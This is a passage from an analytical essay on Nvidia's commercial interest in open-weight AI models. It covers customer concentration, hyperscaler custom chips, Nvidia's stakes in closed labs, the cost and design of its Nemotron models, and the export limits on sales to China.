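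Nagle and Yue also found that many customers kept paying for closed models when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Moving those customers to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. They suggested possible reasons, including the cost of switching, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models. Spolsky had made a similar point about office software, which people were slow to replace even with a free alternative. This weakens the K3 example, which assumes that everyone switches as soon as the price is lower. But it also means open models had a lot of room to grow, and Tunguz's figure suggests some of that growth has since happened.

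### Nvidia's growth after the sell-off

Nvidia's revenue grew 65% in fiscal 2026, which began on 27 January 2025, the day of the sell-off. Investors who sold because they expected orders to collapse were wrong, at least over that period. The growth is much weaker evidence for Huang's explanation that cheap open models increased demand for chips.

The main difficulty is that other buyers were spending heavily for their own reasons. Zhang and colleagues report that the four largest U.S. cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital spending in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. Much of that spending went into data centers that serve closed models or the companies' own products.

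Closed labs were making very large commitments too. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cited press reports that Anthropic had at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade. It must pay roughly 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI reportedly expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030. Not all of this money goes to Nvidia, but this spending could have made chip sales grow rapidly even if DeepSeek had never released R1.

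At the CES press session, Huang also said that open models had driven demand "tremendously" and that this was why the cost of renting Hopper GPUs, an older generation of Nvidia chips, was rising. Rents on old chips normally fall, so an increase is a good sign that demand was exceeding supply. But demand from closed labs raises rents just as much as demand from startups running DeepSeek's models. Nvidia's accounts don't separate chips by the kind of model that runs on them, so its sales figures don't show how much of the growth came from open models.

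## 2025 to mid-2026: Large customers, their own chips and Nvidia's investments in them

In fiscal 2026, one direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue and another for 14%, according to its annual filing. Two years earlier, the only customer large enough to list had accounted for 13%. Buyers of that size can demand better terms or design their own chips. If open-weight models spread demand over more companies, Nvidia would have a reason to support those models even if they didn't increase total chip sales.

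### Who the largest customers are

A direct customer is a company that buys from Nvidia itself. Some are cloud companies or AI labs, but others are distributors or server makers. Suppose Microsoft wants 10,000 GPUs. A server maker may buy them from Nvidia, build them into racks and sell the racks to Microsoft. Nvidia would then count the server maker as a direct customer and Microsoft as an indirect one. If OpenAI rents the servers from Microsoft, it is one step further removed from Nvidia. The 22% customer could therefore be a cloud company or a manufacturer filling orders for several cloud companies.

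Nvidia's regional figures show how common this is. Nvidia (2026) attributed 28% of its revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026 to customers headquartered in Taiwan. That is far more hardware than Taiwan's own AI companies could plausibly use, and most of it presumably went through the island's server makers to data centers elsewhere.

Nvidia estimates its indirect sales from purchase orders and other data. It says that some indirect customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue, but does not name them or give their shares. It also says that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting capacity from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI is the most likely candidate because it describes itself in those words.

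In the first half of fiscal 2027, the largest direct customer's share of Nvidia's sales was down to 16%, but the top three together made up 44%.

### What a large buyer can demand

The customer behind 22% of Nvidia's revenue spent about $47.5 billion in fiscal 2026, so a 10% discount would have cost Nvidia about $4.75 billion. All of that would have come out of gross profit, because Nvidia would still have had to make and ship the same chips. Nvidia would have needed about $6.7 billion in extra sales to earn it back at that year's gross margin. If a thousand customers had split those purchases equally, a 10% discount for one of them would have cost less than $5 million.

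If the customer in the example is a server maker, it probably has less power than the example suggests, because it mostly buys what its own clients have ordered. The cloud companies that placed those orders would have the leverage.

Large buyers don't seem to have forced prices down so far. Nvidia's gross margin was 75.0% in the July 2026 quarter, up from 72.4% a year earlier. But Nvidia was also short of supply, so if a buyer rejected the price, someone else would take the chips.

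Payment terms are a clearer sign of leverage. Nvidia normally expects payment shortly after delivery, but it has given some customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year. A startup with a few hundred GPUs is unlikely to get a year. The money customers owed Nvidia rose from $38.5 billion in January to $63.1 billion in July. Nvidia attributed the increase partly to longer payment terms on large agreements, and rising sales also explain some of it.

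### Custom chips

At a 75% gross margin, customers pay Nvidia four dollars for every dollar it spends on production. A company that designs its own chip can avoid much of that markup, although it still has to pay its own engineers, a manufacturer and usually a design partner. Suppose, using invented figures, that the design costs $1 billion and each chip saves $10,000 compared with buying from Nvidia. Before counting the cost of moving its software off CUDA, the company breaks even at 100,000 chips, and only a handful of companies buy that many.

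Five programs matter most to Nvidia. Companies usually state the size of these programs as the electrical power, in gigawatts, that the finished data centers will draw.

| Program | Main commitments | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU | Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to one million, with more than a gigawatt due in 2026, and in April 2026 signed for several more gigawatts from 2027 | In use at Google since 2015 and available to cloud customers |
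| Amazon's Trainium | Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 chips for Anthropic in October 2025; OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to use about 2 gigawatts | In large-scale use; third generation launched in December 2025 |
| OpenAI's chip, designed with Broadcom | The two companies announced 10 gigawatts in October 2025, for completion by the end of 2029 | First installations planned for the second half of 2026 |
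| Microsoft's Maia | Microsoft's own data centers | Second generation, built for inference, launched in January 2026 |
| Meta's MTIA | Meta's own data centers | In use for ranking and recommendations; Meta announced four new generations in March 2026 |

Nvidia told shareholders that customers had deployed nearly 9 gigawatts of Blackwell, its main generation of AI chips in fiscal 2026. OpenAI's plan with Broadcom is larger than that, but it runs to 2029, while the Blackwell chips are already in use.

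Huang played down the trend in his April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that Anthropic accounted for essentially all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. He also said Google and Amazon had won that business partly by investing in Anthropic when it needed billions of dollars and Nvidia wasn't ready to invest. His account is plausible for 2025 but fits 2026 less well, since OpenAI has now committed to Trainium as well as to its own chip.

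The companies with their own chips have also kept buying Nvidia's. In his letter to shareholders, Huang mentions large planned expansions of Nvidia hardware at Amazon and Google through 2027, and an agreement with Meta covering several generations of chips. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) lists Google's and Microsoft's clouds among those receiving Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, by November 2026. So far, custom chips have mostly limited Nvidia's share of a fast-growing market, but its sales to hyperscalers have still doubled in a year. Custom chips may also help these companies negotiate with Nvidia, because they can credibly threaten to use more of their own.

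### The bargaining argument for open models

Days after Huang's post, Forlini (2026) interpreted it in commercial terms in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. OpenAI and Anthropic are both large Nvidia customers trying to depend less on the company, partly by building their own chips. Forlini suggested that users of open models could become Huang's main customers over time.

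A buyer will pay Nvidia no more than the next-best option would cost for the same work. A hyperscaler's next-best option may be its own chip, at close to production cost. A hospital group or a mid-sized software company would have to buy from another chipmaker, which also charges a markup, and may have to rewrite software.

When a closed lab moves its inference to TPUs, it moves the work of all its users at once. If the same users ran open-weight models through a thousand companies, Nvidia would lose the same business only if every company decided to switch, and none of them could afford to design its own chip.

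Governments may be the best example of such customers. Nvidia's sales for "sovereign AI", meaning national computing projects, more than tripled to over $30 billion in fiscal 2026, or about 14% of revenue. A government that wants full control of its AI can't easily get that control with a foreign company's closed model, and few governments could develop a competitive AI chip. Nvidia wrote in the same annual review that "entire nations rely on open models", but it did not say how much of the $30 billion was spent on running them.

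A serious problem with the argument is that many companies that use open models rent hardware or pay a host per token, so a cloud company still buys the chips. Amazon can run an open model on Trainium and sell access through an API, and the customer may never know which chip ran it. Open weights therefore spread out the choice of model much more than the purchase of chips. They help Nvidia most when users buy their own servers or rent from smaller AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which have no chips of their own to promote.

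Nvidia already gets much of its revenue from customers other than the largest clouds. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said these customers account for roughly 50% of data center sales (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Some of them are AI clouds that rent capacity to hyperscalers.

Nvidia is also paying to keep these smaller clouds growing. In the July 2026 quarter it introduced agreements in which an AI cloud buys Nvidia systems and Nvidia promises to rent any capacity the cloud can't sell. The cloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers a better rate, and Nvidia may receive a share of the revenue. These promises typically last six years and totaled $36 billion in July. Nvidia said the aim was to reach startups, model builders, enterprises, research organizations and governments.

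The arrangement is good evidence that Nvidia values a wide customer base, because Nvidia could lose significant money on it. It is weaker evidence of Nvidia's interest in open models, since a closed lab can rent the same capacity.

Hyperscalers have bargaining power, but they pay their bills and can finance their own buildings. Nvidia wrote that AI clouds and model makers lack the credit to secure the long-term contracts they need. Medium-sized buyers may pay closer to full price, but the agreements show that Nvidia has to take on some of their risk to make the sale.

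### Nvidia's investments in closed labs

Nvidia's own investments give it a reason not to want open models to replace closed ones. It put $17.5 billion into private companies and funds in fiscal 2026, up from $1.5 billion the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier.

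At the end of July 2026, Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments and had committed another $25 billion. Nearly half of the $99 billion was in publicly traded companies and some was in infrastructure funds, so not all of it was invested in AI labs.

The announced deals are also larger than the completed ones. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Five months later, Nvidia was still "finalizing" an agreement and warned shareholders that it might not happen. OpenAI then announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia in a February 2026 funding round.

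In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia hardware. Osmonbekov confirmed that Nvidia had invested in both labs by November 2026, but Nvidia's accounts don't show how much it paid either one. In late July 2026, around the time of Huang's post, Nvidia also put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence, a secretive lab led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Forlini described that deal as a way to secure a long-term customer.

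These investments effectively cost Nvidia less than their face value if they lead a lab to buy Nvidia chips it wouldn't otherwise have bought. For example, if Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it all on Nvidia hardware at a 75% gross margin, Nvidia gets back $7.5 billion in gross profit, so its stake has effectively cost $2.5 billion. If the lab would have bought the hardware anyway, the stake has cost the full $10 billion. Critics call these deals circular financing because Nvidia supplies some of the money that customers spend on its products.

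In August 2026, Nvidia made a much larger commitment, agreeing to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments for a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio. The campus will have about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults. The guarantees start in phases from fiscal 2029, shrink over the 20-year leases, and end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

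That exclusivity is probably the most revealing part of the deal. OpenAI has its own chip on the way and has committed to Trainium, and Nvidia is lending it credit to keep both out of a large site. Nvidia evidently considers OpenAI's future orders worth taking a considerable risk to defend.

### How open models could hurt those labs

In July 2026, Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese open models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone in the industry would welcome it. Replit buys access to models, so lower prices would save it money. The closed labs that sell this access would lose revenue, and Nvidia could lose some of the orders paid for with that revenue.

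The Kimi K3 example from the DeepSeek discussion can now include this effect. At an elasticity of 0.5, switching from Claude Fable 5 to K3 raised the customer's spending on computing from $10 to $18 and cut the seller's markup from $40 to $9. Let *s* be the share of the markup that either seller spends on more Nvidia hardware, for example to train its next model. Nvidia-related spending then changes from

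10 + 40*s* to 18 + 9*s*

The two are equal when *s* is 8 ÷ 31, or about 26%. The switch to the open model helps Nvidia if the sellers spend less than that share of their markup on its hardware, and hurts it if they spend more. At an elasticity of 1, the customer's total bill stays at $50, and Nvidia gains unless the sellers spend their entire markup on its hardware.

The share varies widely between labs. Anthropic runs mostly on Google's and Amazon's chips, so much of its spending does not go to Nvidia. Nvidia could easily gain overall if a customer left Anthropic for an open model running on Nvidia GPUs.

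OpenAI reportedly expects to spend far more than it takes in through 2030, and it depends on investors who expect large profits later. If open models made those profits look unlikely, OpenAI might have to cut its chip orders by more than the revenue it lost. In effect, *s* can exceed 100% for a lab that spends borrowed or invested money.

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", since a slowdown in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. Gains on shares, mostly unrealized, made up $23.7 billion, or about 17%, of Nvidia's pre-tax income in the first half of fiscal 2027. In the following quarter, net gains fell to $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on private companies.

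The chip orders matter more to Nvidia than the shares, though. If its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic were worth the $40 billion given in the two announcements and lost half their value, Nvidia would lose $20 billion once. A 10% fall in data center sales from the July 2026 rate would reduce its gross profit by about $27 billion every year.

Open models have a related weakness as a source of demand, because developers who give away their main product may struggle to pay for training the next one. In its July 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia warned that future demand may depend on whether customers and partners, "including those developing open models", can earn revenue and keep investing in computing. Huang doesn't usually say much about this risk when he promotes open models, which is a reason to take the warning seriously.

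### Why Nvidia gains from having both

Nvidia would do best if many labs, open and closed, competed to buy its chips. Closed labs raise enormous sums and spend much of the money on hardware. Open models bring in customers who want control of their own systems or can't afford a closed lab's prices, and they make it harder for any one lab to dominate. Nvidia would lose most if two or three closed labs controlled most of the demand and could run their models on their own chips. A market with only open models would be better for Nvidia than that, but spending on training might be much lower.

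Huang's public position that the world needs both open and closed models closely fits this interest. He made a similar point to investors in August 2026, saying that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout". According to Thurrott's *Nvidia Revenues Jump 106 Percent to $96.2 Billion*, he contrasted this with "multiple frontier labs scaling in parallel" and "a thriving open-model ecosystem". His letter to shareholders had also presented new orders from Anthropic and Meta as evidence of a more diverse customer base. He seems to care at least as much about how many independent buyers there are as about whether they publish their weights.

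Huang may sincerely believe this, but a supplier to both sides would also say it to maintain good relations, and the position alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It does rule out the theory that Nvidia backs open weights in order to replace the closed labs. In the July letter, Huang asked Washington to leave open models alone, but he didn't ask for anything that would stop OpenAI from selling closed ones. OpenAI also signed the letter, and within about a month Nvidia was guaranteeing OpenAI's rent.

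## 2024 to June 2026: Nvidia's own open models, their cost and their return

Nvidia also develops its own open models. ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI* called Nvidia the world's largest publisher of open AI models. Some of its models are among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, which Nvidia later agreed to buy. Some of the benefits of training these models don't require Nvidia to publish anything, so the harm that restrictions on open weights would do to this work depends on why Nvidia trains them.

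### From research models to Nemotron 3

Nvidia's early contributions to language models were mostly tools, such as Megatron-LM, which splits the training of one model across many GPUs. According to the timeline in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, Nvidia released its first Nemotron model, with 8 billion parameters, in November 2023. Nemotron-4 340B followed in June 2024. It was a dense model, meaning it used all 340 billion parameters for every token, and Nvidia sized it to fit on a single server with eight H100 GPUs. Nvidia promoted it largely for producing synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another).

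For about a year after that, Nvidia partly built on Meta's Llama models, training them further to make Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B (October 2024) and Llama-Nemotron (May 2025). Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice presidents who lead the Nemotron project, told Interconnects that Nvidia's teams had been duplicating each other's work. One group would have a model and another a dataset, and each effort needed its own GPUs. Nvidia eventually brought the teams together in a project with more than 500 technical staff.

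In December 2025, Nvidia announced Nemotron 3, a family of models in three sizes for building AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks.

| Release | Parameters (total / used per token) | License | Published besides the weights | Standing at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024 | 340 billion / all | Nvidia's own; commercial use allowed | Description of the synthetic-data method; a second model for grading answers | Roughly level with other open models in Nvidia's tests |
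| Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | 31.6 billion / 3.2 billion | Nvidia's own; commercial use allowed | Datasets, code and training recipes | Ahead of comparable public models in Nvidia's tests |
| Nemotron 3 Super, March 2026 | 120 billion / 12 billion | Nvidia's own, with termination clauses | Datasets | First among open-weight models on PinchBench, a test of agents |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | 550 billion / 55 billion | OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive license | Training data, recipes and practice environments | First among U.S. open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |

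The rankings for Super and Ultra come from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter articles *Open-Source Speed Demon* and *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. Ultra's ranking covers only U.S. models, which implies that at least one foreign open-weight model scored higher. Digital Applied (2026) wrote that Ultra's main appeal was its speed and openness rather than "a new capability ceiling".

Ultra hasn't obviously caught up since then. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 about seven weeks later, and Newsquawk's *Nvidia (NVDA) is aiming for the new model* summarized a report by The Information that Nvidia now wants the largest Nemotron 4 model to match the world's best open models. That goal suggests Ultra doesn't already match them. Nvidia said on 1 December 2026 that the first Nemotron 4 model, Super, would arrive in early 2027 and generate tokens five times faster. Faisal (2026) reported in *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron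 4, Its Next Open AI Models* that a larger Ultra and a smaller Lightning would follow. The family shares a number with the 2024 model but has a new architecture.

Ultra is cheap, at a median price of $2.60 per million output tokens, but Digital Applied found that it used 2.3 times as many output tokens as the median model in the same evaluations. Its answers would therefore cost a customer about as much as those of a model that charged $6 per million and used the median number of tokens. This is less of a drawback for Nvidia than for the customer, because Nvidia sells processors.

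Nvidia also publishes models for other fields. In his May 2026 letter to shareholders, Huang counted six families: Nemotron, Cosmos for simulating the physical world, GR00T for robots, Alpamayo for self-driving cars, BioNeMo for biology and chemistry, and Earth-2 for weather and climate. By October, Nvidia had added Kumo for business data and Ising for quantum computing, according to Briski's *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (2026). The robot and car models support what Nvidia calls its physical AI business, which brought in $6 billion in fiscal 2026.

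In March 2026, Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition, a group of outside companies that contribute data and expertise to its language models. The coalition had added cybersecurity companies by December. It gives Nvidia specialist data that it would struggle to collect alone, and gives members a reason to build their products on Nemotron.

### How the design suits Nvidia's hardware

All the Nemotron 3 models use a mixture-of-experts design, as DeepSeek's do. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's technical report on the smallest model, a component called a router in each expert layer picks 6 of 128 experts for each token, and two shared experts process every token. The model uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, which saves a great deal of computation.

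The design doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts. A large model's experts are usually spread across many GPUs, and each token's data has to travel to the right ones and back. That favors systems with very fast connections between chips, which Nvidia also sells. For Super and Ultra, Nvidia used a variant called LatentMoE, which compresses each token's data before sending it to the experts, and used the saving to include more experts.

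The models also combine two kinds of layer. An attention layer, the standard kind, stores information about every earlier token and uses it to process each new one. If an agent's working text grows from 10,000 tokens to a million, the storage grows a hundredfold. A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of fixed size. The summary loses exact details, so Nvidia keeps some attention layers to look them up. Because the hybrid models store less, one GPU can serve more agents at once.

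Super and Ultra also include a small component that guesses the next few tokens, which the full model then checks all at once. Checking three tokens takes little longer than producing one, because a GPU often spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating with them.

These methods can work on any modern AI chip. NVFP4, the number format Nvidia used to train the models, is much more specific to Nvidia's hardware. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, but NVFP4 uses four, which allow only 15 different values. To make up for this, each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.06, the factor is about 0.01, and the GPU stores 0.031 as 3 and reads it back as 0.03.

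The scaling factor takes eight bits, so each number needs 4.5 bits on average. Ultra's 550 billion parameters would fill 1,100 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 310 in NVFP4, though the actual NVFP4 file is somewhat larger because Nvidia keeps the most sensitive layers at higher precision. The weights alone would need seven GPUs with 180 gigabytes of memory each at 16 bits, and two in NVFP4.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips calculate directly in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format. Its older Hopper chips can't, and AMD's recent chips support a similar format with different scaling. Developers had mostly used such small formats to compress finished models. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Super was the first Nemotron 3 model that the company trained in NVFP4 from the start, on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the recipe at a larger scale and the instabilities that arose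 in training. Labs deciding whether to trust the format with an expensive training run now have two public examples, which help Nvidia advertise Blackwell.

Nvidia said Super was about as accurate as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, two open-weight models of similar size, but generated tokens up to 2.2 times as fast as GPT-OSS and up to 7.5 times as fast as Qwen. Nvidia chose the test conditions, and these figures are maximums, so typical gains may be much smaller. Even so, a customer who switched from Qwen could need far fewer GPUs for the same work. That could reduce Nvidia's sales unless use grew enough to make up for it, as in the efficiency argument in the DeepSeek discussion.

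Huang answers that electricity, not demand, limits how much AI a data center can produce. An operator with 100 megawatts will fill the site with chips however efficient its models are, and a more efficient model lets it sell more tokens from those chips. This argument is persuasive for large sites that are short of power, but less so for a company whose single rack of servers already meets its needs.

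### What Nvidia learns by training models

In January 2026, Nathan Lambert, the host of Interconnects, asked Catanzaro why Nvidia releases Nemotron. Catanzaro replied that the project serves two purposes, the first being "to make it possible for NVIDIA to continue to exist as a company". Nvidia's chips are fast because they are specialized, so its engineers must decide years ahead which calculations to speed up. A wrong guess about number formats, for example, would waste part of every chip.

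Catanzaro said Nvidia can't get the answers by surveying its customers. Labs such as Meta try to help, but what they know about designing large models is expensive to discover and they guard it closely. Nvidia therefore runs its own experiments. One example he gave was mixture-of-experts designs, which affect how Nvidia builds networks between chips. Another was sparsity, a way to skip calculations that involve zeros. Nvidia's GPUs have supported it since the Ampere generation of 2020, but Catanzaro thinks developers don't use it enough, and his team is trying to work out how they could use it more.

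This is a strong reason for a chip company to train large models, and Catanzaro said that charity had nothing to do with the decision. But the same lessons could come from a model Nvidia kept private, so they aren't a reason to publish one. Nvidia has a related interest in other companies' open models, because its engineers can study the designs of DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models in a way they can't study Claude's.

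The project's second purpose is to help outside developers, which requires publication. Catanzaro compared it to the early days of CUDA. In 2006, when he was a graduate student at Berkeley, Nvidia's chief scientist, David Kirk, visited and suggested trying the new platform. Catanzaro rewrote part of a machine-learning program in about 15 minutes, and it ran roughly 200 times faster than his code for an ordinary processor. He wants Nemotron to reach the next such student, so Nvidia also releases data and methods. Lambert pointed out that publishing the data used for the first stage of training carries legal risk, and Catanzaro said the company had been "a little gun-shy" about openness until 2025.

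If the US government had restricted open weights in 2026, Nvidia would probably have kept training Nemotron for the first purpose but lost most of the benefit of the second. The restrictions would have wasted only part of its investment.

### Licenses and rival hardware

Super's original license allows commercial use, but a user loses all rights by removing the model's safety guardrails without replacing them, or by suing Nvidia over patents or copyright. Nvidia chose a more permissive license for Ultra, whose model card (Nvidia, 2026) names the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1. That license lets people use, change and redistribute the model, and doesn't require them to run it on Nvidia hardware.

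In practice, people can run Nemotron on other chips. Unsloth, an outside company, made *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a compressed version of a model that Nvidia released in October 2026. It comes with instructions for running it on a Mac, and recent Macs contain no Nvidia hardware. Nvidia puts its own effort into versions for its GPUs, including the NVFP4 edition of Ultra. It lets rivals benefit from its models without doing much to help them, which is about what one would expect from a company that gives models away to sell chips.

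NemoClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents that Nvidia prepared for its March 2026 conference, is slightly harder to explain as a way to sell Nvidia hardware. AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* described it as hardware-agnostic and said Nvidia had pitched it to companies including Salesforce, Cisco and Google. But agents use a lot of tokens, and most AI chips in use come from Nvidia, so the company can expect much of the added work to run on its hardware.

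Nvidia's open models attract outside developers because a finished model can be adapted with little training. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of Super for British and Welsh users and lists nine training datasets. They total about 712 million tokens, or 0.003% of what Nvidia used for the first stage of Super's training. Only about 46 million of those tokens come from Welsh legislation, parliamentary proceedings and chat. Such a project would be far too expensive if it had to train a model from scratch.

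### The reported $26 billion

In March 2026, WIRED reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* repeated the figure, attributed it to a securities filing, and added that Nvidia executives had confirmed the plans to WIRED.

The filing is almost certainly Nvidia's quarterly report for October 2025, but it contains no such plan. It lists $26 billion in multi-year "cloud service agreement commitments" as of October 26, 2025, which are contracts to rent computing from cloud companies. Nvidia expected to use them for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its service that provides computing to customers. The passage doesn't mention open models. *Nvidia Open-Weight Models*, a post on a personal blog, traced the number to the same line and called WIRED's version "journalism synthesis, not literal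 accounting".

Nvidia's annual filing put these commitments at $27 billion three months later, and they had reached $29 billion by July 2026, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Both figures are updates of the earlier $26 billion total, not additions to it.

The cost of Nvidia's open models could be well below $26 billion, because Nvidia also uses the rented computers for other research, and cloud companies may take back some of the capacity. It could also be higher, since the figure leaves out salaries and the computers that Nvidia owns. Spread evenly over five years, $26 billion is $5.2 billion a year, or 28% of Nvidia's research and development spending in fiscal 2026. That seems high for models alone, but it is useful as a rough upper estimate.

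### What the models would have to earn

At $5.2 billion a year, the models would cost 2.4% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue. To cover that from chip sales, Nvidia would have to divide the cost by its gross margin:

$5.2 billion ÷ 0.711 ≈ $7.3 billion

That is 3.4% of the year's revenue. Nvidia has grown so much since then that the same spending is now easier to justify.

| Basis | Revenue at a yearly rate | Gross margin | Extra sales needed | Share of revenue |
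|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | 71.1% | $7.3 billion | 3.4% |
| Quarter to July 2026, times four | $384.8 billion | 75.0% | $6.9 billion | 1.8% |
| Quarter to October 2026, times four | $463.2 billion | 75% (assumed) | $6.9 billion | 1.5% |

If the cost has risen in line with the cloud commitments, to $5.8 billion a year, the July figure becomes 2.0%. Sales that Nvidia avoids losing count as much as new ones. If lessons from Nemotron prevented a design mistake that would have cost Nvidia 2% of its revenue, the project would have paid for itself even if the models' users bought no extra chips.

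It is hard to tell whether the models add that much. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that leading Japanese companies and research institutions were building specialized models with Nemotron, and Huang's letter lists the security company CrowdStrike, the drugmaker Lilly and Mercedes-Benz among those building specialized AI on Nvidia's platform. Neither source gives the resulting sales. Many of these customers would probably have bought Nvidia hardware to run Llama or Qwen instead. While chips are scarce, extra demand mostly lengthens the wait for them or keeps prices up, so part of the return would come later. Nvidia also sells AI Enterprise, a paid software suite for customizing and running models, but it doesn't report how much of that income depends on Nemotron.

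Nvidia needs a much smaller rise in sales to recover the cost of publishing its models than the cost of training them. If it would train them anyway to design better chips, publishing them adds only the extra work, the legal risk and the loss of whatever it could have charged for access. If those came to $500 million a year (an invented figure), a sales increase of less than 0.2% would cover them.

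### Huang's reasons and the gap left by Meta

In his May 2026 letter to shareholders, Huang calls open models "essential" because they speed up research by exposing designs and training methods, and help security companies build defenses. He says they also let countries develop AI that suits their own languages and values, and let businesses train specialized models on private data. Elsewhere in its annual review, Nvidia adds a commercial reason, saying that as developers build and deploy models, "demand for AI infrastructure grows with it".

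Nvidia states its commercial motive even more directly in its annual filing, where it writes that it has released open models more quickly "in support of market development". This agrees with what Catanzaro said in a much less formal setting, and neither Nvidia nor Catanzaro had much reason to make the company look less generous than it was. It doesn't prove, however, that Huang's other reasons are insincere.

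The Decoder offered a further explanation, concluding that Nvidia was filling a gap left by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, partly in response to Chinese models. Until 2025, Meta's Llama models were the obvious American choice for developers who wanted open weights, and Nvidia built on them too. Lambert told Catanzaro that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had made an excellent case for open models and then "changed his mind". Catanzaro said that closed models were "doing pretty well" and that the open side needed more energy.

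Meta's retreat from open models explains rather well why Nvidia released its own models faster after 2025. As long as Meta paid for good open models, Nvidia got much of the benefit for free. Lambert argued that companies like Nvidia may be the only ones with an obvious business model for replacing Meta's models, because they can earn the money back on hardware. The retreat can't explain why Nvidia began releasing models, because Nvidia began in 2023, when Llama was flourishing.

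### Competing with customers

Nvidia sells chips to nearly every major AI developer, and it now gives away models that could compete with the ones many of those customers charge for. Its executives said they weren't trying to compete with proprietary models, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants to Be Your Open Source Model Provider*. Huang's letter praises closed services as "excellent for general intelligence use cases" and mentions that Nvidia's staff use OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Catanzaro said that other companies may depend on a model for their income, whereas Nvidia depends on its systems.

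These answers describe Nvidia's intentions, but its models compete with closed ones whenever a customer could use either. A company choosing a model to sort its emails could pay $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5 or $2.60 for Ultra, and if Ultra is good enough, Anthropic loses the sale. The closed labs are fairly safe from Ultra for now because their best models can do work that it can't. Kimi K3 is a bigger threat to them. While Nvidia's chips are scarce, the labs also can't easily punish the company by refusing to buy them.

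Smaller developers of open models are more exposed to competition from Nvidia. Huang's letter lists the startup Reflection among Nvidia's new customers, and Reflection plans to build its reputation on its own open models. It has to raise money to train them, while Nvidia can give away competing models and recover the cost from hardware sales. Catanzaro said that Nemotron "is not trying to be the only project out there", and Nvidia does publish data and methods that such startups can use. But if Nemotron 4 becomes as good as Nvidia hopes, investors might reasonably question what a second American developer of open models would add.

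## April 2025 to July 2026: Lost sales in China and open models on rival chips

Chinese companies develop many of the strongest open-weight models, but Nvidia can sell very few chips in China. In its annual filing for fiscal 2026, Nvidia described its problems with export licenses for China, then immediately warned that open-source AI, "if deployed on our competitors' platforms", could reduce demand for its products. In the annual review published with that filing, Nvidia told shareholders that demand for AI infrastructure grows as developers deploy open models. Both statements can be true because open models increase demand for processors, but buyers may choose those from Huawei, AMD or Google over Nvidia's.

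Suppose customers switch from a closed model to an open one. Let *a* be the share of the closed model's computing that ran on Nvidia chips, *b* the share of the open model's computing that does, and *G* the factor by which total computing changes. If Nvidia earns the same on each unit of computing, it gains when

*G* × *b* > *a*

The shares in these examples are invented. If the closed lab did only 30% of its computing on Nvidia chips and the open model's share, *b*, is 80%, Nvidia gains even if total computing falls by half. If the closed lab's share was 90%, total computing has to grow by 12.5% for Nvidia to break even. If so many people also run the open model on Huawei systems that *b* drops to 40%, total computing must more than double before Nvidia is better off. Nvidia's interest in open weights therefore depends on *b*, which Nvidia controls least in China.

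### Nvidia's sales in China

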